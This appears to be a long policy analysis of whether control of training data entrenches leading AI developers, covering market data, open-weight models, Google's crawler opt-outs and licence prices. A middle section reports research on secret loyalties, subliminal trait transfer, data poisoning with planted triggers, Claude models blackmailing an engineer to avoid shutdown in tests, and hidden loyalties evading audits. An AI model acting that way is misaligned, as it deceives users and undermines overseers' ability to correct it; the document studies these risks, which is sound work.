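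In their work, the cheapest plan when data is expensive is to buy less of it and train on it more times, which a company like Tarn can do. But for any fixed stock of unique data, there is a model size beyond which a larger model does worse, however much computing power the developer has, so a newcomer can't keep making up for missing text by building a bigger model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports evidence that model size and data interact, so the gain from doubling the data would depend on the size of the model, an effect the table leaves out.

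### New developers, falling prices and the open-weight gap

Market figures are a more direct test of the argument. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and its count of active models rose from 22 to 453.

To see how many of these developers matter to customers, the OECD plots each model's quality, measured by a weighted average of common benchmarks, against its price per token on cloud services. Each month it draws a line through the cheapest models at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on the line rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stay on it for only a few months. The eight include specialised newcomers as well as large technology companies. However, a small model can be on the line because of its low price, so not all eight can necessarily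 train the most capable models. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

Its price index, which adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may not have fallen as far, because AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. The fall in prices also may not be due to competition, since better chips and software lower everyone's costs, and even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall. The rapid changes in which models offer the best value are better evidence of competition.

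Abbott's main evidence is the progress of open-weight models. Abbott argues that if the leaders' data were decisive, the gap between closed and open models should have widened or held steady. Instead, on some benchmarks, it shrank from 8.04 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. Those figures were more than a year old when Abbott used them.

In newer measurements, open models trail closed ones by months. The September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report gives an average lag of about four months on an index by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete half the time. By the time open models catch up, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The most recent estimate is Raschka's, at 93 days for the start of December. According to MIT Sloan, the economists Nagle and Yue found earlier that open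 models usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year before.

These methods differ too much for their results to be combined into one trend, but the newer ones all give a lag of three to five months. This seriously weakens the view that exclusive data gives the leaders an unreachable advantage. But it is not enough to support Abbott's argument, which depends on the gap continuing to shrink rather than leveling off at three or four months. Also, some of the open-weight developers, such as Alibaba, have plenty of data, while others may have kept up partly by training on the leaders' outputs.

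### Why market shares are hard to measure

Competition authorities usually look at market shares to judge whether a company has power. The available shares for AI models are mixed. Abbott and Marar cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 61.3 percent of the chatbot market in December 2025 and Google's Gemini had 14.6 percent. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) reports 2025 shares for coding of 42 percent for Anthropic's Claude and 21 percent for OpenAI. It also cites Nagle and Yue's finding that closed models handled 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56 percent of tokens in August 2026 on a similar service run by Vercel.

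None of these covers the whole market, and OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of it. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four possible measures (turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic) and argues that data that is both complete and comparable is hard to get. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model once and runs it on its own computers for a year, the developer earns nothing, no outside service counts the tokens, and nobody visits a website. A count of downloads would include the hospital, but would give it the same weight as a student who tried the model for an afternoon. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, likewise calls the existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

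Thomas concludes that where nobody can measure market shares properly, authorities can't define the market, calculate shares and assess power as separate steps, and have to examine competition as a whole. Thomas recommends more surveys to help them do this. One useful question would be what customers would do if the price of their current model rose 10 percent. The measurement problem affects both sides of the debate over data, because ChatGPT's 61 percent doesn't establish that OpenAI has market power, and the 56 percent on Vercel's service doesn't establish that open models keep OpenAI in check.

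### Turnover within a closed group

Abbott and Marar sometimes treat turnover among the leading models as if it were entry, though the same few companies could keep trading first place without any newcomer joining them. They observe that the five best language models of November 2024 were all new or recently updated, and infer that the cost of data had not held back entry or innovation. Four of the five came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and the fifth from the Chinese company 01.AI. An update by an established developer counts as innovation but not as entry. All three of today's leading developers already had a model on that list.

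Abbott and Marar also cite Korinek and Vipra's count of 17 laboratories that had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. That is strong evidence that newcomers could reach a level that had recently been the best in the world, although the leaders had advanced further by then. In Mozilla's ranking for September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Along with the OECD's figures, this suggests that many new developers enter just below the top but very few enter at the top.

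Customers may be part of the reason. Abbott and Marar expect them to switch easily, since software can now send each request to whichever model suits it. Yet the closed models in Nagle and Yue's data cost six times as much as open ones on average, and people often chose them even when an open model was both cheaper and better. Küsters and Kullas suspect that brand loyalty, switching costs and poor information explain this. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) similarly attributes the greatest risk of lock-in to the apps and phone systems built around models, and less of it to data or chips. Easy switching would help a better newcomer win customers quickly, but it would also let a leader with slightly better data attract more users, and so strengthen the data feedback loop.

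### Computing power as the rival explanation

Computing power is the obvious candidate for what keeps the top group small. Küsters and Kullas, of the think tank cep, rank it as the industry's most serious bottleneck and call concerns about training data moderate. Nvidia sells between 80 and 92 percent of AI chips, depending on the segment, and three companies control 63 percent of the cloud market. In 2024 the two researchers expected a few developers to take most of the market for models. They now find that market much more competitive, but warn that the cost of the next generation could concentrate it again.

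The sums involved support their ranking. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies made capital investments of $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026, though not all of that is for AI. By comparison, OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or around $50 million a year. A developer that can afford the computing power for a leading model can afford many such licences, but Tarn can afford neither.

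Abbott concedes that training the best models is expensive but argues that high cost alone is not an unlawful barrier. This defends the legal conclusion but makes the argument less reassuring, since a customer with three suppliers may not care whether chips or data keep out a fourth.

Computing power and data are also hard to separate, because a developer needs more of one to make full use of the other. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with a billion parameters needs only about 20 billion tokens to make the best use of the computing power used to train it, and free web archives hold many times that amount. A shortage of text begins to matter for models thousands of times larger, which only the richest developers can train. Most of the newcomers in the OECD's count may never have come near that limit. A newcomer that raised enough money to train such a model would reach it, and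 would then be bidding for private archives against the leading companies.

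## The case that control of data is control over what models say and do

The dispute over barriers to entry is about how many companies can train a leading model. Other writers care more about what each company puts into its model. More than a billion people use AI, and whoever selects the training data has some influence over the answers they get. On this view, a market with five strong competitors would still be dangerous if any of them could give its model a political slant, or a loyalty that customers didn't know about.

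Most people agree that training data affects what models say, but they disagree about how precisely a developer can steer a model by choosing its data, and about whether anyone outside the company would notice.

### From training data to political power

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that the few actors with the skills and resources to build the most advanced AI systems could use them to spread the version of events they prefer. Making AI widely available might not help, because widespread machine-written falsehoods could lead people to rely on a handful of sources they trust. Either way, a small part of society would control what most people hear. One of the paper's examples is a fact-checking AI that corrects most misconceptions but gives false information about human rights violations by certain countries. Users who had found it reliable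 on everything else would have little reason to doubt it on that subject.

AI could concentrate force as well as information. Dictators have needed large numbers of people to watch and administer everyone else, and those people could refuse. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would let a much smaller group do the same work. Such a regime might also last longer, because a dictator's death has often given opponents their chance, and AI systems don't die. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that AI could entrench the values it is trained on. If developers had trained advanced AI on the moral views of the 1960s, many people at the time would have seen no problem with it, and the systems might have kept those views alive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this "value lock-in" as a risk that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

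Data plays only a small part in this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues list it with computing power and data centres among the things few people hold, but they write mostly about who controls the finished systems. They want strict controls on access to the most powerful models, combined with strong checks on whoever has access. They don't recommend giving everyone these models, because that would make terrorism easier.

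Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, connect the argument more closely to training in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who attempt a coup need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working. If AI systems do those jobs, whoever commands the systems no longer needs those people. The researchers worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems, and secret loyalties. A system with a secret loyalty behaves normally almost all the time but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. The head of an AI company could order such a loyalty built into a system, which could then help build it into its successors.

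For the plotters to succeed, the system's loyalty would have to hold in situations nobody had trained for, survive later training, and escape the notice of colleagues and evaluators. A government or an army would also have to give the system real authority. We can learn something about the technical conditions from experiments on small models, but very little about the political ones.

### When developers need less from people

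People who supply training data can lose power when models learn to produce it themselves. A developer that depends on programmers, translators and doctors for examples has to keep them willing to help. They can ask for more money, or refuse to take part if they object to what the company is doing. Once a model can write examples of the same quality, their refusal does the developer little harm. The developer then loses a reason to listen to them, as would a ruler who no longer needed millions of officials. Grey and Segerie describe the general form of this worry, in which automation ends people's economic relevance.

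Suppose a checked legal translation is worth €100 to a developer. If only one translator can supply it, that translator could charge up to €100. Now suppose a model can produce a draft that needs only a quick human check, for a total of €8. The translation is still worth €100 to the developer, but the translator can't charge much more than €8 for it. A model can therefore lower the price without replacing people completely.

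This argument applies best to people whom developers now pay. Someone who wrote forum posts in 2015 had no leverage to lose, because developers copied the posts without asking. Some specialists might even gain leverage. If models write 99 percent of the examples and only a few surgeons can supply the rest, those surgeons may be able to charge more. Developers would also still need people if fears of model collapse proved correct, and laws on disclosure or collective bargaining could give suppliers leverage that the market doesn't. People can also put pressure on developers as customers, employees and voters. Losing leverage over data would matter most if developers also no longer needed people as workers or customers.

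### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly use models to write and grade the data for other models, so a slant in one model could spread to many. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this can happen even when the data has no visible connection to the slant. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent of the time after it.

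Cloud and colleagues found that the preference didn't pass between models built on different base models, and a simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + δ those of the teacher, so that δ includes whatever change produced the love of owls. For a given piece of training text, let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jδ. A student that starts from θ₀ and takes one small training step of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, changes its parameters by

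$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

Multiplying the student's changes by the teacher's, one parameter at a time, and adding up the results gives

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

This sum is never negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Usually it moves the student closer to the teacher overall, including on owls. A student that started from different parameters would have a different J, so the guarantee would no longer hold. The derivation covers only a single step and doesn't show how strongly a trait will pass to the student.

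Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits, always with a teacher and student built on the same model.

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Student's behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number sequences | French for 23.5% of such prompts | 0% for prompts with male names |
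| Cheated at chess | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French experiment is the most relevant to secret loyalties, because the student learned a condition as well as a behaviour, without seeing a name or a word of French in training. Dubiński and colleagues name secret loyalties as one reason for their work, but they used simpler stand-ins because real loyalties are hard to produce and measure.

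The students always fell short of their teachers, and some of the results depended on what the students trained on. The letter-counting student trained on ordinary text. The students in the French and chess experiments trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information. A developer has those probabilities for its own models, while someone who copies answers from a chatbot gets only the text. In another test, the trait was the ability to reproduce an arbitrary mathematical function. Students trained on probabilities partly learned it, but those trained on text learned only the format of the answers.

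Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model, or train it further, with fewer computing resources by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the old ones unchanged. In one of their experiments, a model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent when each test conversation opened with the same standard instructions as the training data. Without those instructions, it was only 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did transfer preferences by training all the parameters, though in a much smaller model, so the method of training may not be the whole explanation.

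Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can pass between unrelated models, though it passes much more often between related ones. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's chosen animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same small model, this happened in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When they came from different model families, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger models of the OLMo and Qwen families for any of three animals.

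These limits matter for Forethought's worry about loyalties that pass from one generation of AI to the next. Hidden signals of this kind are a weak way to pass on loyalties when a developer starts each generation from new random parameters. A loyal model would probably have to write examples whose meaning was slanted, which a careful reader might notice. Hidden transfer is easier between models that share a base. Suppose Tarn trains an open-weight Qwen model on answers from another company's modified version of the same model. Tarn's engineers could check every answer for accuracy and still end up with a model that has a trait none of them wanted.

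### Documents that outsiders plant

People other than the developer can also shape a model through its data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make each model misbehave in response to a particular phrase, while 100 were not. The number hardly depended on dataset size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

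An outsider who gets a few hundred pages into a web crawl, or an employee acting alone, might change how a model behaves without the company's leaders knowing. This possibility weakens the idea that control of a vast dataset brings exclusive control of the model. It also makes a developer's power to filter data partly a power to protect users, so a rule that stopped developers from rejecting documents could make models less safe.

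The planted behaviour was much simpler than a loyalty, though. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the behaviour they had planted. Their largest model was small by current standards, so their work doesn't establish how many documents it would take to alter a leading model after filtering and post-training.

### How precisely developers can shape a model

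Developers also try to give models particular values, and they report mixed success. In fictional test scenarios, some 2025 Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training data to stop this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

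| Additional training data | Approximate size (million tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenes like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenes, with better explanations of why | 30 | 3% |
| More of these improved scenes | 85 | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | 1% |

The most obvious method, showing the model good behaviour in situations like the tests, achieved little. The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much of the improved test-like data, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because the conversations taught the reasons for good behaviour. The quality of the writing also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and without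 that step the rate was 19 percent.

Three million tokens is tiny next to the trillions that developers use in pretraining. This supports the view that whoever chooses the data has a lot of power over a model, and that small sets of carefully written examples may matter more than huge archives. Nothing in the method restricts it to good values. A developer could presumably rewrite the advice to fit a different constitution, though the experiment didn't try this.

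But Anthropic had to test many datasets to find one that worked, and it judged them mostly with tests it had designed itself. Good test results can also mislead. Training on scenes like those in the tests lowered misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenes, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

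The researchers also had a model write documents about Claude's constitution and fiction about AIs that behave admirably, then trained on both. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent in one experiment, and in others the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they trained on beforehand.

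OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misbehaving AI and found that the effects tended to disappear once the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the model scored about the same whether its documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, and a developer can't assume that a method will work just because it worked for a competitor.

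The imprecision of these methods eases some fears more than others. A model that helped with a coup would have to recognise its patron's interests in situations nobody had foreseen, which takes a breadth of generalisation that developers struggle to achieve and that a model giving slanted answers about one politician doesn't need. For now, narrow manipulation looks much easier than flexible loyalty, but research that helps developers instil good values more reliably could reduce that gap. Imprecise control isn't harmless either, since a developer that fails to produce the values it wants will still release a model with values it didn't intend.

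### xAI's plan to rewrite its training data

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, provides the most explicit example of a plan to change a model's views through its data. In June 2025 its head, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the company would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then train on the result. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage, and asked X users to supply "divisive facts" for the training. Musk had recently criticised Grok's answers on political violence for repeating what the established media said.

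Every developer removes material it considers bad, and Reflection had models rewrite textbooks for Beam. Musk's plan differed in scale and in that he had publicly objected to the political content of the model's answers. If one company decided what counted as an error across all its training data, users could not tell whether it had corrected a mistake or deleted an opinion.

The work xAI has documented since then falls well short of the plan. The model card for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, lists "internally generated data" among the sources but doesn't describe a rewritten corpus. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Grokipedia is closer to the plan, but its launch didn't show that xAI had trained a model on it.

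The best-documented changes in Grok's behaviour in the summer of 2025 came from sources other than training data. In July, Grok's account on X praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed instructions in the account's code, which it said were separate from the underlying model. Users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by changing the model's instructions.

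If that account is right, Grok 4 deferred to its owner without anyone telling it to, which would look much like deliberate loyalty to outsiders. The episode also shows that data is only one means of shaping a model. A company can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon, but rewriting a whole corpus and retraining on it would take far longer. A rule that covered only training data would not restrict the faster method.

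### What outsiders can detect

Some developers are open about the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic writes that the content "directly shapes" what Claude does. Anthropic also concedes that training is difficult, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what Claude will do.

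Publishing such a document lets a journalist put a few hundred questions to Claude and check the answers against the stated intentions, and a customer who dislikes the values can choose another model, though users still don't get a vote on the document. Competition therefore gives people some protection against open shaping, but much less against hidden shaping, because customers won't leave over something they don't know about. This is why falling prices and a growing number of developers don't reassure people who hold the third view.

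Developers keep much of how they shape their models private, including their filters, data mixes and grading instructions, partly for the ordinary commercial reason that rivals would copy them. Outsiders may therefore be able to measure a slant in a model without being able to find out whether anyone intended it.

Slants on common subjects are fairly easy to measure, since anyone can ask several models the same questions every month and compare the answers. Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions is much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models a hidden loyalty to a politician. Auditors who could only question the models missed the loyalty unless they knew which politician it favoured, but screening the training data flagged planted examples.

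An auditor who can read the training data therefore has a big advantage over one who can only chat with the model, but reading the data wouldn't catch everything. The number sequences in Cloud and colleagues' experiment would have looked innocent to any reader. Li and colleagues' result means that an auditor who saw only the fine-tuning examples could miss the earlier documents that changed their effect. To catch such cases, auditors could test copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training and look for changes that the data doesn't explain. If the model is closed, only the developer has those copies, so outsiders would need its permission or a legal right to inspect them.

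## Who can get web pages, books and video

Most of the people who made the news articles, books and videos that predate AI training never dealt with an AI developer. If a few developers can get this material on better terms than everyone else, that supports the argument that control of training data entrenches them. Creators, rather than rival developers, are the ones with a grievance if every developer gets it on much the same terms.

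Google is the developer most often accused of having better terms, because website owners depend on its search engine for visitors. The best evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, in which Google executives testified in the spring of 2025 about how the company trains its Gemini models.

### One crawler, several uses

Google's crawler, Googlebot, copies web pages for the search index, and Google also makes training data from those copies. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) describes the Google Common Corpus, a large scrape of the web that Google filters and uses to train its base Gemini models. This is one side's filing. Its description of the corpus comes mainly from the government's expert witness, Gregory Durrett, and its account of what publishers can opt out of comes mostly from Google's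 witnesses.

A publisher can object by naming Google-Extended in its robots.txt file. Google-Extended is not a second crawler. Googlebot still copies the page, and Google then leaves it out of some uses:

1. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, trains the base Gemini model without the page. The Gemini app and Vertex, a cloud service for businesses, also stop using it for grounding, which means looking up web pages to answer a question.
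2. The search division takes the finished base model and may train it further on the page, as long as the result is for use in search.
3. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, can still draw on the page and link to it.

Eli Collins, a vice-president at DeepMind, confirmed the second step under cross-examination. When a government lawyer asked whether the search division could train on data that publishers had opted out of training, he replied, "Correct — for use in search," according to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

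A publisher could stay out of AI Overviews by adding a tag that removes every preview of its text from Google's results, or by blocking Googlebot. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta called blocking "not a tenable choice", because the publisher might disappear from search.

| Publisher's choice in 2025 | Base Gemini trains on the page | Search models may train on it | AI Overviews may use it | Page appears in search |
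|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt out through Google-Extended | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block Googlebot | No | No | No | Possibly not at all |

Google had considered giving publishers more control. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) describes an internal slide with options ranging from doing nothing new to letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews only. In April 2024 Google kept the existing arrangement and planned to "silently update" its documentation. But in March 2026 it announced that it was developing an opt-out for AI features in search, and it expected to launch part of this in June, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. That same month, Britain's competition authority ordered it to give publishers such a choice.

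*Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field* (Jing, 2026) argues that the arrangement harms rival developers as well as publishers. A newspaper can block OpenAI's GPTBot without losing anything in search, so OpenAI has to offer it something. But it may lose most of its readers if it blocks Googlebot, so Google can take its articles without paying. Jing thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals should sue.

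The tie between search and AI gives Google an advantage in answering search queries, and a smaller one, if any, in training a general model. A publisher can keep its content out of training for the base Gemini model, which competes with GPT and Claude, about as easily as it can refuse OpenAI. It cannot do this as easily for the models inside search. That is a large exception, since about 1.5 billion people were using AI Overviews by the time of the trial, and they could have put many of their questions to a chatbot instead.

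### What the 80 billion tokens were

Google's *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), a draft that became a trial exhibit, gives figures of 80 billion and 160 billion tokens for something much smaller than Google's training corpus. Jing applies them to the whole corpus, writing that honouring publishers' opt-outs would have removed about half of it.

Google staff wrote the draft in August 2024, when they were planning a Gemini model dedicated to search. In a list of ways to get better pretraining data, they suggested adding text that Google had filtered out of its Common Corpus "because of GE", meaning Google-Extended. They estimated that the filter had removed 80 billion of one subset's 160 billion tokens. The subset's name looks like "Indies" in the public copy, which is a poor scan, but it may be "Indics", which would mean text in Indian languages.

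In court, Mehta asked Collins whether publishers' opt-outs had removed 50 percent of the tokens, and Collins said that was correct. The exchange left out that the figure covered only a subset. Bloomberg's report of it also omitted this, and later writers applied the figure to everything Google trains on.

The draft's figure of 160 billion tokens is implausibly small for Google's whole corpus. Reflection trained Beam on about 13.7 trillion unique tokens, roughly 86 times as many.

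Jing also treats the 80 billion tokens as text that Google kept. But the staff who wrote Google's draft were describing text that Google had already removed from the corpus for its general models, which suggests that it was honouring the opt-outs there. They wanted a search-only model so that they could use the text again. The draft doesn't establish that Google did use it again, and Collins testified that he didn't know how much extra data the search division had.

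Even so, opt-outs covered half the text in at least one part of the web, so a developer that could disregard them would have twice as much text from that part. The value of the extra text is hard to estimate because scaling laws describe a model's whole dataset, not one small part of it. But if the subset really was Indian-language text, which is much scarcer on the web than English, speakers of those languages might notice the difference even if the model's average loss barely changed.

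### Which crawlers publishers block

If publishers are more afraid of offending Google than OpenAI, they should block Google's AI control less often than they block OpenAI. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* tested this by checking archived robots.txt files from throughout 2023 for the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. The table combines its findings with results it reports from two other trackers.

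| Websites | Block OpenAI | Block Google's AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries, end of 2023 | 48% | 24% |
| Of these, sites in Germany | 60% | 60% |
| Of these, sites in Poland | 20% | 7% |
| 1,156 news publishers, mostly American, early 2024 | about 50% | about 40% |
| 1,000 most popular sites of any kind, early 2024 | about a third | about a tenth |

Jing cites this survey as confirming that a large majority of major news publishers block OpenAI. That was true in the United States, where 79 percent did, but not across the ten countries surveyed.

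Publishers blocked OpenAI more often than Google nearly everywhere, and 97 percent of the sites that blocked Google also blocked OpenAI. Fear of losing search traffic could explain this. So could two facts that the Reuters Institute mentions: ChatGPT was better known than Google's chatbot, and OpenAI published its blocking instructions seven weeks before Google did. The German figures show that publishers don't always block Google less often, and the gap among the 1,156 publishers was only about ten percentage points.

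Blocking has since become normal. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by January 2026, 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler or control used for AI training. In a similar count two years earlier, 61 of 106 sites did. The two countries' sites blocked training crawlers at nearly the same rate, but 58 percent of the American sites blocked Google-Extended and only 29 percent of the British ones did. British publishers may worry more about their search rankings, or may have decided that Google-Extended covers too few uses to be worth blocking.

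In the same analysis, only nine of 50 leading sites admitted the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl, a result that matters more for small developers. Only Anthropic's training crawler was admitted by fewer sites, at eight. A publisher that blocks Common Crawl may be aiming at OpenAI, but OpenAI has its own crawler and can offer to pay for a licence. Tarn has neither the crawler nor the money, so it loses the articles altogether. Blocking gives publishers some bargaining power over rich developers, but as a side effect it leaves poor developers with less data.

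These percentages measure what publishers have requested through robots.txt. Tobitt notes that developers can ignore these requests or buy the pages from a third party that scraped them. An industry body for online advertising also found that many robots.txt files contained typing errors that could stop them from working. News is also only part of the web. In C4, an older dataset that Google made from Common Crawl, news and media made up 13 percent of the tokens, even with Wikipedia included in that category.

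### The advantage of having copied early

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers led from MIT, traced how robots.txt files and terms of service changed over time on about 14,000 web domains that supply three popular training datasets (*Consent in Crisis*, 2024). Between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024, sites holding about 5 percent of the tokens in C4 began using robots.txt to bar AI crawlers. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent. Terms of service that restricted crawling covered 45 percent of C4.

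The audit is now more than two years old, and Tobitt's figures suggest that at least news sites have continued in the same direction. The audit's most useful finding may be the difference between 5 and 28 percent. The sites that closed first were disproportionately the ones developers most wanted, so a newcomer that counts only tokens will underestimate what it has lost.

A developer that crawled those sites in 2020 still has its copies. Radsch sees this as the advantage of collecting early. The copies may have become more valuable, since text from before 2022 contains very little machine-generated writing.

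But Common Crawl also kept copies, in an archive that goes back to 2008 and that anyone can download. This gives a newcomer much of what the open web contained before sites restricted access. Reflection, which was founded in 2024, still started from 245 billion raw pages. Newcomers can't use an archive to get recent material from sites that have since restricted access, but early movers can't get that material either unless they pay. The early movers' head start in web text is therefore real but limited, and it should shrink as old news and their other copies go out of date.

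It is harder to judge how much of this text the leading developers hold. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked developers to describe their data. In the center's *Google Transparency Report*, Google lists web documents, code, images, audio and video but declines to give further details "for security reasons".

### Video and speech

Access to video is much less equal than access to text. In a second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative examined nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024, recording by hand each one's sources and licence terms. Over 70 percent of both the speech data and the video data came from one source, probably YouTube, which Google owns.

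The audit found that researchers who needed video used YouTube far more than any other source. It covered only datasets that anyone could inspect, so it can't establish what Google or OpenAI trained on. YouTube is harder to replace than a single newspaper, because a developer who can't use one newspaper can use another, while no other video source is comparable to YouTube.

Google also has a better legal position than its rivals because uploaders have to let it train on their videos. Since December 2024, YouTube has allowed creators to let outside companies train on their videos too, but the setting is off by default, and YouTube's ban on scraping still applies.

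Even so, Google's ownership of YouTube has not stopped others from using its videos. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of them to get text for GPT-4. Google's own staff also cannot use all of YouTube as they like. In the 2024 draft, they proposed investigating a large collection of YouTube videos that they might be able to use in search "but not in Gemini/Vertex", so there was evidently some restriction on using YouTube videos in the company's general models.

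Owning YouTube could give Google a large and lasting advantage in models that generate video or learn from it how objects move. For models that mainly read and write, YouTube is a source of transcripts, and rivals have other sources of text. Measuring the advantage would require comparing the same model trained with and without YouTube, and nobody outside these companies has published such a comparison.

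### What licences cost

A developer that wants to avoid lawsuits can buy permission. Most contracts are secret, but journalists and the companies themselves have disclosed some prices.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Informa, an academic publisher | Microsoft | An initial $10 million, then yearly payments |
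| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years |

Some of these deals let the developer show articles in its answers as well as train on them, and News Corp's price includes credits for using OpenAI's products. Dividing the dollars by the number of words therefore doesn't give a market price.

There is a rough market price for ordinary material, though. In 2024 a data seller told Reuters that developers were paying about a tenth of a cent per word of text and between $100 and $300 per hour of longer film. Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens come to about 10 trillion words, which would cost around $10 billion at that rate. Nobody pays anything like this for web text. Compared with the sum that developers avoid by copying pages for free, even the News Corp contract is small. If courts or legislators took away the freedom to copy, the price of a general training set would rise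 beyond the reach of nearly every company that now trains one, and the few that remained would be very rich. (The same million hours of video that OpenAI transcribed would have cost between $100 million and $300 million.)

Few of the known contracts are exclusive, as Radsch also found. Informa described its deal with Microsoft as non-exclusive. The government asked the court to forbid Google from making exclusive deals with publishers, but Mehta refused because the government had "presented no evidence" that any existed. Google's economic expert, Lorin Hitt, testified that "everybody's working with everybody else", and the government offered no rebuttal. Several publishers had contracts with both Google and a competitor.

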